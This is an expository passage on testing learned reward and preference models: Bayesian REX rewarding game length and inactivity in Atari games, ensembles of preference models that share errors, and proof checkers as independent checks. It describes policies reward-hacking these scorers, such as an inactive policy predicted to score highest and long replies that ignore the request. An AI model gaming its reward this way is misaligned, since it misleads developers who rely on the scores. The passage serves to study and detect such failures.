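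### Separating features that rise together

A model can also pass a truncation test by relying on the wrong feature. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from its method, Bayesian REX, which trains a network to describe each moment of a video game with 64 features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It then samples about 200,000 sets of weights, and sets that better fit the ranked demonstrations appear more often. Each set predicts a return for any policy.

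The researchers reused the T-REX demonstrations, the best of which scored 1,332 in the game Beam Rider. They tested the method on four policies of increasing skill and on one that did nothing.

| Policy | True score | Length in steps | Average predicted return | Return that 95% of samples exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| B | 703 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,829 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
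| D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The predictions ranked A to D correctly, although C and D played better than any demonstration. But the better policies also played longer games, so the researchers suspected that the method might simply be rewarding length. They added the inactive policy to test this. Its game continued until the emulator stopped, and it had the highest average predicted return.

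In another test, the researchers held length constant by recording four human games of 1,000 steps each. One person played well, one played badly, one moved and fired but tried not to hit anything, and one flew into enemy bullets. Their average predicted returns were 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6, in the same order as their true scores. The learned reward depended on more than length, but in a long enough game, length outweighed everything else.

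The developer of a language model can use the same approach. The developer first measures which features usually rise together from the losing response to the winning one, then writes pairs in which those features don't rise together, such as a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one, and has judges compare them. In the earlier example with correctness and length, a single such comparison settled whether padding helped. The developer can use the new comparisons for testing or training, but needs a separate set for each.

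This approach works only for features that someone thinks to separate. Brown's team knew from earlier work that learned rewards for these games often favour survival. When a kind of behaviour is new, people may not know which feature to suspect.

### Disagreement as a warning

A developer who doesn't know which feature to suspect can check whether different scorings that fit the comparisons disagree. The last column of the Beam Rider table shows the result of such a check. The inactive policy had a high return under most of the sampled scorings, but under at least 5% of them its return was −1,557 or lower, far below any other policy. Disagreement this strong means that the comparisons provide little evidence about a policy, whatever its average score.

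Bayesian REX worked very well in small simulated worlds. Brown and colleagues generated 100 grids of 36 squares, with four features placed at random, and ranked runs of completely random play by their true reward. They compared Bayesian REX with an established method that learned from the same number of optimal demonstrations. The table shows how far each method's policies fell short of the best possible return.

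| Runs | Bayesian REX, ranked random play | Established method, optimal play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.779 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Rankings of 20 random runs were enough to find a nearly perfect policy. But the true reward was a weighted sum of four features supplied to the method in advance, and the random runs included many combinations of those features. When the comparisons are between essays, the reward usually isn't a weighted sum of known features, and the essays usually don't include many combinations of the features that matter.

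The warning failed in the game Seaquest, where the method had to learn its own features. Doing nothing earned no points, but its average predicted return and the return that 95% of samples exceeded were both very high. Nearly all the sampled scorings shared this error, so they differed little. Adding one recording of inactivity to the ranking fixed the problem.

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

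When preference models are large neural networks, developers often train a group of them, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 models for each task by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

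Combining five preference models made optimisation safer, especially when the models had different pretraining. It didn't prevent overoptimisation, because all five made some of the same errors. They all gave a high score to one long reply that failed to address the user's request, and policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement cannot reveal such errors. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus an error that all the models share and another error of its own. If the shared error has variance S, the individual errors are independent with variance U, and there are J models, then

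variance of the error in the average score = S + U/J

expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. With five models and U equal to 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whatever S is. But the error in the average score has a variance of 0.2 if S is 0 and 1.2 if S is 1. Two ensembles can therefore disagree equally while one has six times the error variance of the other. Increasing the ensemble with S equal to 1 from five models to 100 would reduce its error variance only from 1.2 to 1.01.

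Analyzing an ensemble's scores cannot, by itself, reveal an error that all its models share. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five models each give a response 8 points, its true quality may be 8 with no shared error, or 3 with a shared error of 5. Afrin and Shihab conclude that distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble or a further assumption.

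Simple preference models can look especially reliable by this measure. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023), Go, Kruszewski and colleagues had a language model rate responses on 13 named qualities, such as readability and factuality. They added length as a 14th feature and fitted one weight to each. Two such models, fitted to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, agreed much more closely about selected responses than two ordinary preference models did, so the choice of comparisons mattered less. But both models relied on the same language model's ratings, so both would miss an invented source that it couldn't recognise as invented.

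An outside measure of quality can reveal an error shared by all the models in an ensemble, but the measure has errors too. If a stronger judge underrates a response, every model in the ensemble will seem to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. They recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

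### Domains with independent checks

In some domains, a program can verify work that no judge could assess. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, however long or difficult. A developer could train a preference model on comparisons between attempts at easy theorems, then use it to choose between attempts at much harder ones. The checker would show whether the chosen proofs were valid, and whether a policy trained on the preference model's scores produced more valid proofs. Unlike a truncation test, this can measure extrapolation beyond what people can judge.

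Even a formal proof check confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what the mathematician intended or that the result is interesting. Other automatic checks are weaker. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that unit tests for computer programs are always incomplete, and that automatic grading in mathematics usually ignores the intermediate steps and can misread an answer.

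Success with proofs is limited evidence about qualities that no program can verify, such as good judgement in medical advice. A proof checker makes no systematic errors about validity, but judges of advice may reward confidence or miss a subtle danger. The best type of model may also differ between checkable and uncheckable tasks. In the tests by Razin and colleagues, implicit models beat ordinary preference models on mathematics and programming but did worse on general requests, so a developer who compared them only on mathematics and programming would have chosen the worse type for general requests.

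Failure is more informative than success. If a training method cannot extrapolate from easy proofs to hard ones when every label is correct, we have little reason to trust it with harder advice and less reliable labels.

Developers can also add checkable parts to work that is otherwise hard to check. They could plant an error in an excellent report and see whether its score falls, or ask for forecasts and wait for the outcomes. These tests can show whether good writing outweighs accuracy in the scores, but not whether the model recognises an original argument.

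### Choices when a comparison is unsettled

Even after all these tests, a developer may not know which of two policies is better. Breakout, another game in the Bayesian REX study, shows what the developer can do in that case. The best demonstration scored 32. One policy scored slightly higher, another had trained on the learned reward, and a third never released the ball.

| Policy | True score | Average predicted return | Return that 95% of samples exceed |
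|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the demonstrations | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

The trained policy was by far the best, but its scores varied enormously across the sampled scoring functions. Brown and colleagues suggest that this was because no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings couldn't rule out that the player should hit only the lower ones.

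The best response is to gather data where the scorings disagree, if judges can still tell which behaviour is better. The researchers added one recording of the trained policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one of the inactive policy, ranked below them. With these two recordings, the return that 95% of samples exceeded rose to 289.1 for the trained policy and fell to −13.5 for the inactive one.

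If judges can't help, the developer can add an assumption, for example that hitting a brick is good in any layer. This would rule out the scorings that penalise the upper bricks. The developer should state it and report what the comparisons imply without it, so that others can see how much of the conclusion depends on the assumption.

A developer who cannot justify an assumption can plan for the worst case by ranking policies by the return that 95% of samples exceed. The first policy ranks highest on this measure. Choosing it avoids the inactive policy but gives up most of the possible gain, because it scores 41 instead of 401.

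Sometimes the developer needs an estimate instead of a choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the estimate whose largest possible error is smallest. In their example, the aim is to estimate how strongly a person, Alice, prefers one driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback leave a range from −0.62 to 1.02, where a negative number means she prefers the other policy. The method gives the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64. The estimate is fairly close to the true value of 0.39, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. A developer who reported only the midpoint would hide this. If the possible error is too large, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting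 more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee.

The developer can also decline to use the score. This makes sense when a mistake would be serious, nobody can judge the behaviour, and no assumption about it has good support. The preference model can still rank familiar responses while people decide about the others. In Breakout, declining would have meant keeping a policy that scores about 32. With medical advice, a doctor might read an unusual answer before it goes to the patient.
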